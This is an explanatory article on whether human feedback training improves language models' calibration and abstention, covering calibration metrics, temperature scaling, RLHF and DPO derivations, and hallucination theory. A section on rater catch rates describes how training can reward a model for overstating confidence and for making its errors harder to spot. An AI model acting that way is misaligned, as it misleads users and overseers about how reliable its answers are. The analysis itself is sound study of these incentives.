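# Does human feedback training improve AI systems' calibration and awareness of their own limits?

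## What calibration is and how human feedback training works

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Part of this later training uses human judgements. People compare answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Users often can't check a chatbot's answers, so it matters not only how often the chatbot is right, but also whether its confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is right, and whether it declines when it has no reliable answer. Raters pick the answer they like better, and their choices don't necessarily train the model to match its confidence to its accuracy.

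### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, stated the condition formally for classifiers of images and documents:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

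Here $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ is the right answer, and $\hat{P}$ is the system's confidence. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a calibrated system can still be wrong about any one of them. A system is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

Nobody can check the condition at every value of $p$ with a finite number of answers. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight proportional to its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

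$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10. The model is overconfident overall, with an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 65%.

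A model that gives the same 200 answers but attaches "65%" to every one has an ECE of zero. Its confidence can't help a user identify wrong answers, though, because the 70 wrong answers have the same score as the 130 right ones. The model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the numbers are. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

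A third measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when one reports one's true probability. Calibration and discrimination both feed into it. Here are the three measures for four imaginary models that all get the same 130 of 200 answers right:

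| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half (70 right), 60% on the other (60 right) | 0.10 | 0.555 | 0.2450 |
| 65% on everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2275 |
| 70% on one half (70 right), 60% on the other (60 right) | 0 | 0.555 | 0.2250 |
| 95% on every right answer, 85% on every wrong one | 0.33 | 1 | 0.2545 |

The last model separates right from wrong perfectly but has by far the worst ECE. The uninformative 65% model has a better Brier score than the original model, because the original's overconfidence worsens its score more than its slight ability to tell the two halves apart improves it. Any single metric can therefore mislead readers about what a training method did.

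Real systems can also rank questions well while giving poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a given question correctly. After training on trivia questions alone, its predictions for arithmetic problems had a high AUROC of 0.928, but their Brier score was 0.194, not far from the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The model ranked the problems well, but its probabilities were at the wrong level. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC to 0.987 and lowered the Brier score to 0.042. On unfamiliar tasks, predictors trained only on trivia were mostly underconfident.

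ECE figures from different papers also need to be compared with care, since a small difference may mean nothing. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ECE estimates are statistically biased and depend on such choices, which papers rarely justify.

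### Four signals of confidence

An image classifier attaches one confidence score to each prediction. With a chatbot there are at least four things one could call its confidence.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. The model assigns a probability to each token of its answer given the text so far, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so researchers often correct for length. Differences in wording cause a worse problem. Kadavath and colleagues note that a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so that a low probability for either phrase reflects the number of ways to word the answer more than doubt about it. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because researchers can read the probability of an answer's letter directly,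 which is one reason so much of the calibration literature relies on them.

P(True) avoids the wording problem by using a second question. Kadavath and colleagues put the original question and a proposed answer into a new prompt, ask the model whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and measure the probability it assigns to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, their models gave values near 50% for typical answers, and calibration was poor. With twenty examples, calibration was reasonably good. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before the question improved results further, mainly on tasks with short answers.

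Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the confidence a model expresses in its text, either as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words. Anyone can ask a model for it, even if the developer hides the model's probabilities, but the result depends on the wording of the request.

Finally, a model can express uncertainty through its behaviour, by hedging, voicing doubt, or abstaining (declining to answer). Abstention doesn't produce a confidence score, so researchers look at which questions a model declines and whether it would have got them wrong. Abstention also involves a threshold, so a model with excellent P(True) values might still never abstain if its training never taught it to say "I don't know" when the value is low.

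These signals can disagree within one model, so a calibration result can depend on which one is measured. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) examined five chatbots trained with human feedback, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The probabilities that ChatGPT and GPT-4 assigned to their answers were relatively poorly calibrated, but the probabilities that GPT-4 stated in its text were substantially better calibrated.

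Whether training improves calibration depends on which signal is measured, and on whether the測 question is about the signal's level or how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that users, and programs that act on a chatbot's output, see only the generated text. Stated confidence and behaviour are therefore the signals that matter to them. Token probabilities matter more to researchers and to systems that can read them.

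### Temperature scaling

Some miscalibration is easy to repair with temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before that step. For logits of 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Dividing the logits by 2.5 first changes these to about 57%, 26% and 17%. The options keep the same order, so the model's top answer and accuracy don't change. Researchers choose the $T$ that makes the right answers most probable on a set of questions with known answers.

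Guo and colleagues found that this one number worked surprisingly well, cutting the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also suggested that the overconfidence arose because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence. That training involved no human raters, so overconfidence in a chatbot need not come from human feedback.

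Temperature scaling can also help diagnose miscalibration. If one fitted temperature restores calibration, then training mostly raised the model's overall confidence and preserved the information about which answers are doubtful. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares models with and without scaling because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration. Kadavath and colleagues tried scaling on a chatbot trained with human feedback, which looked badly miscalibrated at first. Dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no single temperature can undo.

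Temperature scaling has other limits. For GPT-4, *Just Ask for Calibration* reports that stated probabilities remained better calibrated than the model's own probabilities even after temperature scaling. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token, because the shift in calibration after human feedback training varies in size. It reports calibration 10 to 50% better than with earlier methods on three benchmarks. Fixing the probabilities does not by itself fix how a model expresses confidence in words. Temperature also controls how random a model's generated text is, and when *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) raised it to the maximum, the models still preferred phrases that convey certainty to phrases that convey doubt.

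### From base model to assistant

The standard training recipe dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. The recipe starts with a base model, which is trained only to predict text. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large base model given "The president of the united states in 2006 was" supplied George W. Bush and then rambled on through Jeb Bush, John McCain, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. But the base model's training encourages calibration. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the text.

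Everything after this stage is called post-training. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write them, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. The loss is the same as before, except that it now usually applies only to the answer, not the prompt. If the example answers all sound confident, the model will learn to sound confident too, even before raters have compared any answers.

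Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues say the outcome reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than human values at large.

Rankings are too few and too slow to steer millions of training updates, so the developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x, y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, links these scores to choices:

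$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of one point means that raters should prefer the answer 73% of the time, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences count, since adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. And the 88% is a probability about a rater's choice. The formula has no separate term for whether the answer is true, so truth affects the score only as far as it affected what the raters chose.

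In the final step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper, the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimization algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here and no new human labels at all. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, an unconstrained optimizer would find answers that score well for bad reasons. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

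$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that, in practice, developers subtract the penalty from the reward. An answer that has become ten times more probable than it was at the start loses $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$ points.

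At the optimum of this objective, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model splits 60 to 40 between two answers and the reward model scores the favourite one point higher. With $\beta = 2$, the favourite rises to 71%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 92%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to practically 100%. Its chance of being right has not changed in any of these cases. This concentration of probability on favourite answers is called sharpening, and it is one way post-training can increase overconfidence.

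Preference optimization reaches the same objective by a shorter route. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), solves the formula for the reward, which turns out to be $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from another's. What remains is a loss on pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

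$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

The developer needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, but the comparisons are the same, and any bias in them reaches the model just as it does through RLHF. The term "human feedback training" covers both methods.

### Why it is hard to isolate the human part

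Few current models are post-trained on human comparisons alone. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running the code. This reward does track correctness, but a checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives no extra credit for a well-judged "probably", so RLVR does not automatically reward calibration either. RLVR also optimizes models harder. Lambert notes that RLVR runs may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, and that many developers of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) dropped the drift penalty.

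AI feedback also uses comparisons between answers, but a language model judges them instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, the method that made this approach prominent and that Anthropic uses for Claude, a language model reads two answers and a written principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The rest of the pipeline is the same as with human feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI-written preferences are consistent but carry systematic biases into the trained model. If an AI judge favours confident prose, it will do so consistently. It may have learned that preference from human raters at an earlier stage or from another source.

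Developers mix these methods heavily in their published training recipes. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT on about a million mostly machine-written examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that popularized RLVR, went through SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, a long RLVR run, another round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and finally reinforcement learning with both verifiable rewards and preference reward models. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, were made by training a single student model on the outputs of around ten specialist models. The developers of the leading closed models have not published their full recipes.

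Developers rarely publish calibration measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration figures in none of them. They regard OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which showed calibration before and after post-training, as an exception that later releases did not follow.

This limits what one can infer from the most common comparison, a base model against the finished chatbot. Any difference could come from the SFT examples, the human comparisons, the AI judge, the checker, or the chat format of the questions. Experiments that change only the reward give better evidence. So do open recipes, where one can test the same model just before and just after the preference stage, although this test isolates human judgement only if humans supplied the preference labels, and in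 open recipes they often did not. Studies of the raters and reward models also help, because they show which answers human feedback rewards before other parts of training affect the result.

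## The theory of what human ratings reward when a model is unsure

A model that is 60% sure of an answer can state it flatly, hedge, or say that it doesn't know. Human feedback training makes the response that raters score highest more likely, so we can work out in theory what a given way of rating would teach. One theory predicts harm because optimizing for a reward concentrates a model's probability on its most likely answers. Another predicts harm because guessing is the best policy when a grading scheme gives no credit for "I don't know". But John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that reinforcement learning is also the stage of training that could teach a model when to abstain. These arguments can all be correct, because they make different assumptions about the reward.

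### How optimizing for ratings sharpens probabilities

The optimum of the RLHF objective follows from a short derivation. For a single prompt, one can move the reward inside the logarithm of the drift penalty:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;=\; -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Dividing the last denominator by $Z$, its total over all answers, turns it into a probability distribution:

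$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training can affect only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is $\pi^*$.

With two answers, $Z$ cancels, and the new odds are the old odds times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. In the earlier 60 to 40 example, a gap of 1 with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the favourite from 60% to 92%.

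Sharpening can happen even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a group apart, its favourite answer is right 60% of the time and the alternative 40%, and raters always correctly award 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The favourite then earns 0.2 more on average. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap again multiplies the odds by $e^2$, so the model ends up giving 92% to an answer that is right 60% of the time. Its sampled answers do improve, from 52% right to 58%, because it picks the better option more often. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves more generally that when the reward equals the probability that an answer is acceptable, RLHF shifts the model's output towards more acceptable answers. The same shift makes the token probabilities overstate the model's accuracy.

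Developers usually set the drift penalty $\beta$ low, typically between 0.01 and 0.1 according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. In their version of the optimum, if a share $p$ of raters prefers one answer to another, training multiplies the model's odds of giving that answer over the other by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. When 80% prefer an answer and the starting model gives both answers equal probability, $\beta = 0.1$ raises the preferred answer's probability to 99.9999%. Even a 55 to 45 split becomes 88 to 12. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse.

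Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty, which uses a single weight, $\beta$, both to keep the model near its starting point and to reward spreading probability over several answers. If the spreading term gets its own weight $\alpha$, the optimum becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha} e^{r/\alpha}$. When $\alpha = 1$ and the starting model favours no answer, the trained model gives each answer a probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it. Slocum and colleagues call such a model well calibrated, but it matches the raters' preferences, which need not match the truth. If 80% of raters prefer a popular misconception, the model will give it a probability of 80%. Slocum and colleagues also concede that some sharpening helps when raters disagree at random, since it works like a majority vote. In the preference dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of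 the time, and researchers attribute much of that to noise.

These formulas describe the end point of perfect optimization. Real training runs may stop well before it, so the theory predicts the direction of the change in token probabilities better than its size.

### When a single temperature undoes the sharpening

How much damage sharpening does depends on what the reward tracks. Suppose the reward rises linearly with the log-probability that the starting model gave the answer, so that $r(y) = k \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + c$. Substituting this into the optimum gives

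$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + k/\beta}$$

The new distribution is the old one raised to the power $1 + k/\beta$ and renormalized. This multiplies the logits by the same factor, so dividing them by $T = 1 + k/\beta$ restores the original probabilities exactly. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected their chatbot's calibration with a temperature of 2.5, which would correspond to $k = 1.5\beta$. Their result is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, because other rewards could produce similar results on three evaluations.

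The premise is plausible, because raters may well like answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", human annotators' systematic preference for familiar text over novel alternatives. But a reward can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its starting probability. The table below shows both cases for answer A in an imaginary two-answer question.

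| Starting probability of A | After a reward linear in log-probability ($k = 1.5\beta$) | After a reward that favours A by 1 point ($\beta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 83% |
| 60% | 73% | 92% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

In the middle column, every probability has moved away from 50%, and a temperature of 2.5 moves each one back. In the right-hand column, an answer that was less likely at first has become clearly the more likely one. Temperature scaling can't reverse that because it never changes the order of the options.

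Even in the favourable case, the repair works cleanly only for short answers. The formula above applies to the probability of a whole answer, while ordinary temperature scaling adjusts one token at a time. These are equivalent when the answer is a single multiple-choice letter. Slocum and colleagues point out that in longer text, scaling token by token can change which complete answer is most likely. At a temperature of 1.4, their DPO-trained model produced many non-words. Success on multiple-choice questions is therefore little evidence that the repair will work for essays or medical advice.

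The optimum also predicts what happens to wording. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some feature, such as a confident tone, and 0 otherwise. The average of $g$ then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}\bigl(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr]}$$

with the covariance and the last average taken over the starting model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this result to explain why models come to agree with their users, but it holds for any feature. Training makes a confident tone more common exactly when confident answers tend to have a higher $e^{r/\beta}$ than others. Raters needn't care about tone for this to happen. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that if confident answers from the base model are more often correct, the reward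 model will learn that sounding confident is good and reinforce it. The model may then sound confident on questions it gets wrong as well.

### Why text prediction leaves errors on rare facts

Sharpening can explain why a model is too confident in its most likely answer, but not why it answers at all when it has no real information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

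Kalai and colleagues locate their origin in text prediction, before any human feedback. Their proof compares generating true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set $\mathcal{V}$ and a set of errors $\mathcal{E}$, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now use the base model as a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. Test this classifier on a mixture of half training-type statements and half random errors, and let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid?") be its error rate. The share of errors in the text that the model generates then satisfies

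$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and both imply false output. If it accepts many errors, the model gives each of them a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and therefore often generates them. If it rejects many valid statements, much of the training text lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must place about the same share of its own output there. Valid statements below the threshold have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, because each has a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less, so the rest of that share consists of errors.

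Training on text prediction tends to make $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together would reduce the prediction loss, and training would make that change. So a well-trained base model will generate errors wherever it can't distinguish valid statements from false ones.

Birthdays are the standard example of arbitrary facts, since no pattern connects a person to a date. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate is at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The proof builds on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the fraction of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The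 exact bound also subtracts $\delta$, $2/364$ and $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, which shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows. With 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the lower bound in this example is about 18%.

The theorem defines calibration narrowly. It compares the model with its training text at a single threshold, which is a weaker condition than a low ECE and doesn't measure whether confidence in an answer matches accuracy. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because its output would look nothing like ordinary text. Post-training that eliminated hallucinations would have to make a model less calibrated in this sense, but the model's stated confidence could still be accurate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, rejects the claim that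 hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the source documents could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher with real text, which contains mistakes that models copy.

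### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer when it has no information. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, an answer with probability $c$ of being right earns $c$ on average, so any chance of being right beats abstaining, even a 1 in 365 guess at a birthday. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers compete on these scores, so they have reason to prefer a model that guesses over an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know".

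The theory of when to abstain is much older than chatbots. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an input: answer only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits him with the version that derives the threshold from costs. If a right answer scores $R$, a wrong one $W$ and an abstention $A$, answering is worthwhile when

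$$cR + (1-c)W > A, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c > \frac{A - W}{R - W}$$

Under right-or-wrong grading, $A$ and $W$ are both 0, so the threshold is 0 and the system should always answer. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests announce a threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the preprint mistakenly gives 2) and 9 points for 90%. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its confidence is above the announced threshold and abstains when it is below. Evaluators can check this by comparing accuracy across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence.

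Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, and sharpening distorts them. With a threshold of 70%, a model that is right 60% of the time should abstain. If training has raised its probability from 60% to 73%, as in the middle column of the earlier table, it will answer instead. Someone who knows about the sharpening can correct for it by raising the threshold to 89%, because the same distortion turns 70% into 89%. This correction works only if the distortion is uniform. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input.

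Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading applies directly to RLVR with a right-or-wrong checker, and less directly to human feedback. A rater can prefer "I don't know" to a false answer, but a right-or-wrong benchmark never scores it higher. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions. Human ratings create the same incentive to guess only to the extent that raters give abstention too little credit or fail to notice errors.

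### Schulman's case for reinforcement learning

Schulman, who then led a team at OpenAI working on ChatGPT and RLHF, made the case for reinforcement learning in an April 2023 talk at UC Berkeley. According to an account in The Decoder, a technology news site, he treated a base model as holding something like a graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so it learns to answer from the facts it has stored. Another example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model has not stored the title, the correct answer "Solo" teaches it to produce a title without having that fact. Wrong example answers can teach it to withhold information.

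The person writing the training examples usually can't tell which facts the model has learned, and so can't tell when the answer should be "I don't know". Schulman expected the same problem when a large model generates examples for a smaller one, because the smaller model learns to imitate answers that it lacks the knowledge to support.

Reinforcement learning could avoid this because the model is graded on its own answers. If wrong answers lose points, the model loses them mostly on questions where its information is weak. If the model has an internal signal of that weakness, training can connect the signal to the words "I don't know", without anyone having to list what the model knows. Schulman thought that models could estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. Kadavath and colleagues' success in training a model to predict its own correctness supports this view.

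He still saw a use for imitation, which would teach the model the phrases for expressing doubt or challenging a false premise, while reinforcement learning would teach it when to use them. The model needs to learn the phrases first because the drift penalty can preserve a habit of guessing even when the reward favours abstention. Suppose abstaining on a certain type of question earns 0.2 more reward than guessing, and $\beta = 0.1$. By the formula for the optimum, a model that starts by abstaining 1% of the time will end up abstaining 7% of the time, and one that starts at 30% will reach 76%.

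Schulman also acknowledged that human feedback fell short of the reward his argument needs. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, which makes them hard to grade. Labelers may lack the information to verify a claim, and they reward "what's convincing, what sounds right". He added that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which answer is better but doesn't effectively signal how much better.

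This objection affects when a model should abstain. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the gap between two responses' scores reflects how strongly raters agree on which is better. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know", a gap of 2.2 points, and 73% prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, a gap of 1 point. Chow's formula then gives a threshold of $1/3.2$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by answering whenever it is more than 31% sure. If the two percentages were swapped, the threshold would be 69%. Neither threshold reflects how much harm a wrong answer does, unless raters happen to agree more strongly about more harmful errors.

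In the 2023 conference talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman explained that RLHF puts one stand-in after another in place of what people really want, and that errors can enter with every substitution. His argument establishes that reinforcement learning can teach abstention if the reward is suitable, but not that human ratings supply such a reward.

### How much depends on noticing errors

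An illustration with invented numbers brings these arguments together. Suppose a rater gives 1 point to a right answer, and also to a wrong answer whose error the rater misses. A wrong answer earns −1 if the rater notices the error, and "I don't know" earns 0.3. If the model's chance of being right is $c$ and raters catch a share $q$ of errors, a guess earns on average

$$c + (1-c)\bigl[(1-q) - q\bigr] = 1 - 2q(1-c)$$

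This exceeds 0.3 when $c > 1 - 0.35/q$.

| Share of errors that raters catch | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|
| 30% | always pays |
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 100% | 65% |

If raters catch 30% of errors, a model maximizes its reward by never abstaining, even though these raters dislike errors and give some credit for honesty. If they catch 90%, the model maximizes its reward under the same scoring scheme by abstaining whenever its confidence is below about 61%. Schulman's argument holds for the second group, but with the first group, human feedback rewards guessing over abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues' right-or-wrong exam does.

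The catch rate may change during training. When raters catch 90% of errors, a model with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing, less than the 0.3 it earns by abstaining. If it can write in a way that lowers the catch rate to 30%, guessing earns 0.7 on average. Training then rewards making errors harder to spot more than admitting ignorance.

Human ratings can also distort the confidence a model states. Suppose the model states a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1, and raters add $s$ points if the answer seems right and deduct $s$ if they notice an error. If $c$ is the probability that the answer is correct and $q$ is the probability that raters notice an error when there is one, the expected reward is $s$ times $1 - 2q(1-c)$. For any given question, this is linear in $s$, so the best choice is always full confidence or none. Even raters who catch every error would teach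 the model to claim certainty whenever it is more than 50% sure.

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score removes that incentive, but it can't correct for errors that raters miss. It would train the model to report the probability that its answer will *seem* right, which is $1 - q(1-c)$. If raters catch 30% of errors ($q = 0.3$), a model that is right 60% of the time ($c = 0.6$) would learn to report 88% confidence.

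These derivations cannot determine $q$ or the credit for "I don't know". Both depend on how closely real raters check answers and on whether they prefer an honest admission of ignorance to a fluent mistake.

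## Comparing models before and after post-training

To measure the effects of post-training, researchers put the same questions to a model at two points in its development and compare each version's confidence with its accuracy. Most of these comparisons find that the later version is more overconfident, though researchers disagree about which stage of training causes this. In some studies, the later model is overconfident across all its answers, which fitting a single temperature can correct. In others, its confidence no longer seems to indicate which answers are doubtful, a problem that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

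### The first comparisons

The earliest evidence suggested that human feedback training causes only a mild calibration problem. Kadavath and colleagues tested a chatbot trained this way in 2022 and found that adjusting it to a single temperature of 2.5 largely restored its calibration, though they checked only three evaluations.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) included a plot of calibration before and after post-training. The base model's answer probabilities closely matched its accuracy, while the post-trained model's probabilities were much further from its own accuracy. The plot doesn't show which part of post-training caused the change. It could have been supervised fine-tuning, training on human comparisons or another step, though later papers often cite the plot as evidence that human feedback damages calibration.

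*Just Ask for Calibration*, by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), found that the probabilities chatbots stated were often better calibrated than their token probabilities. It compared the two signals within finished chatbots, so it doesn't show how training affected either one. But because the two can differ, a before-and-after study of token probabilities can't show how training affected stated confidence.

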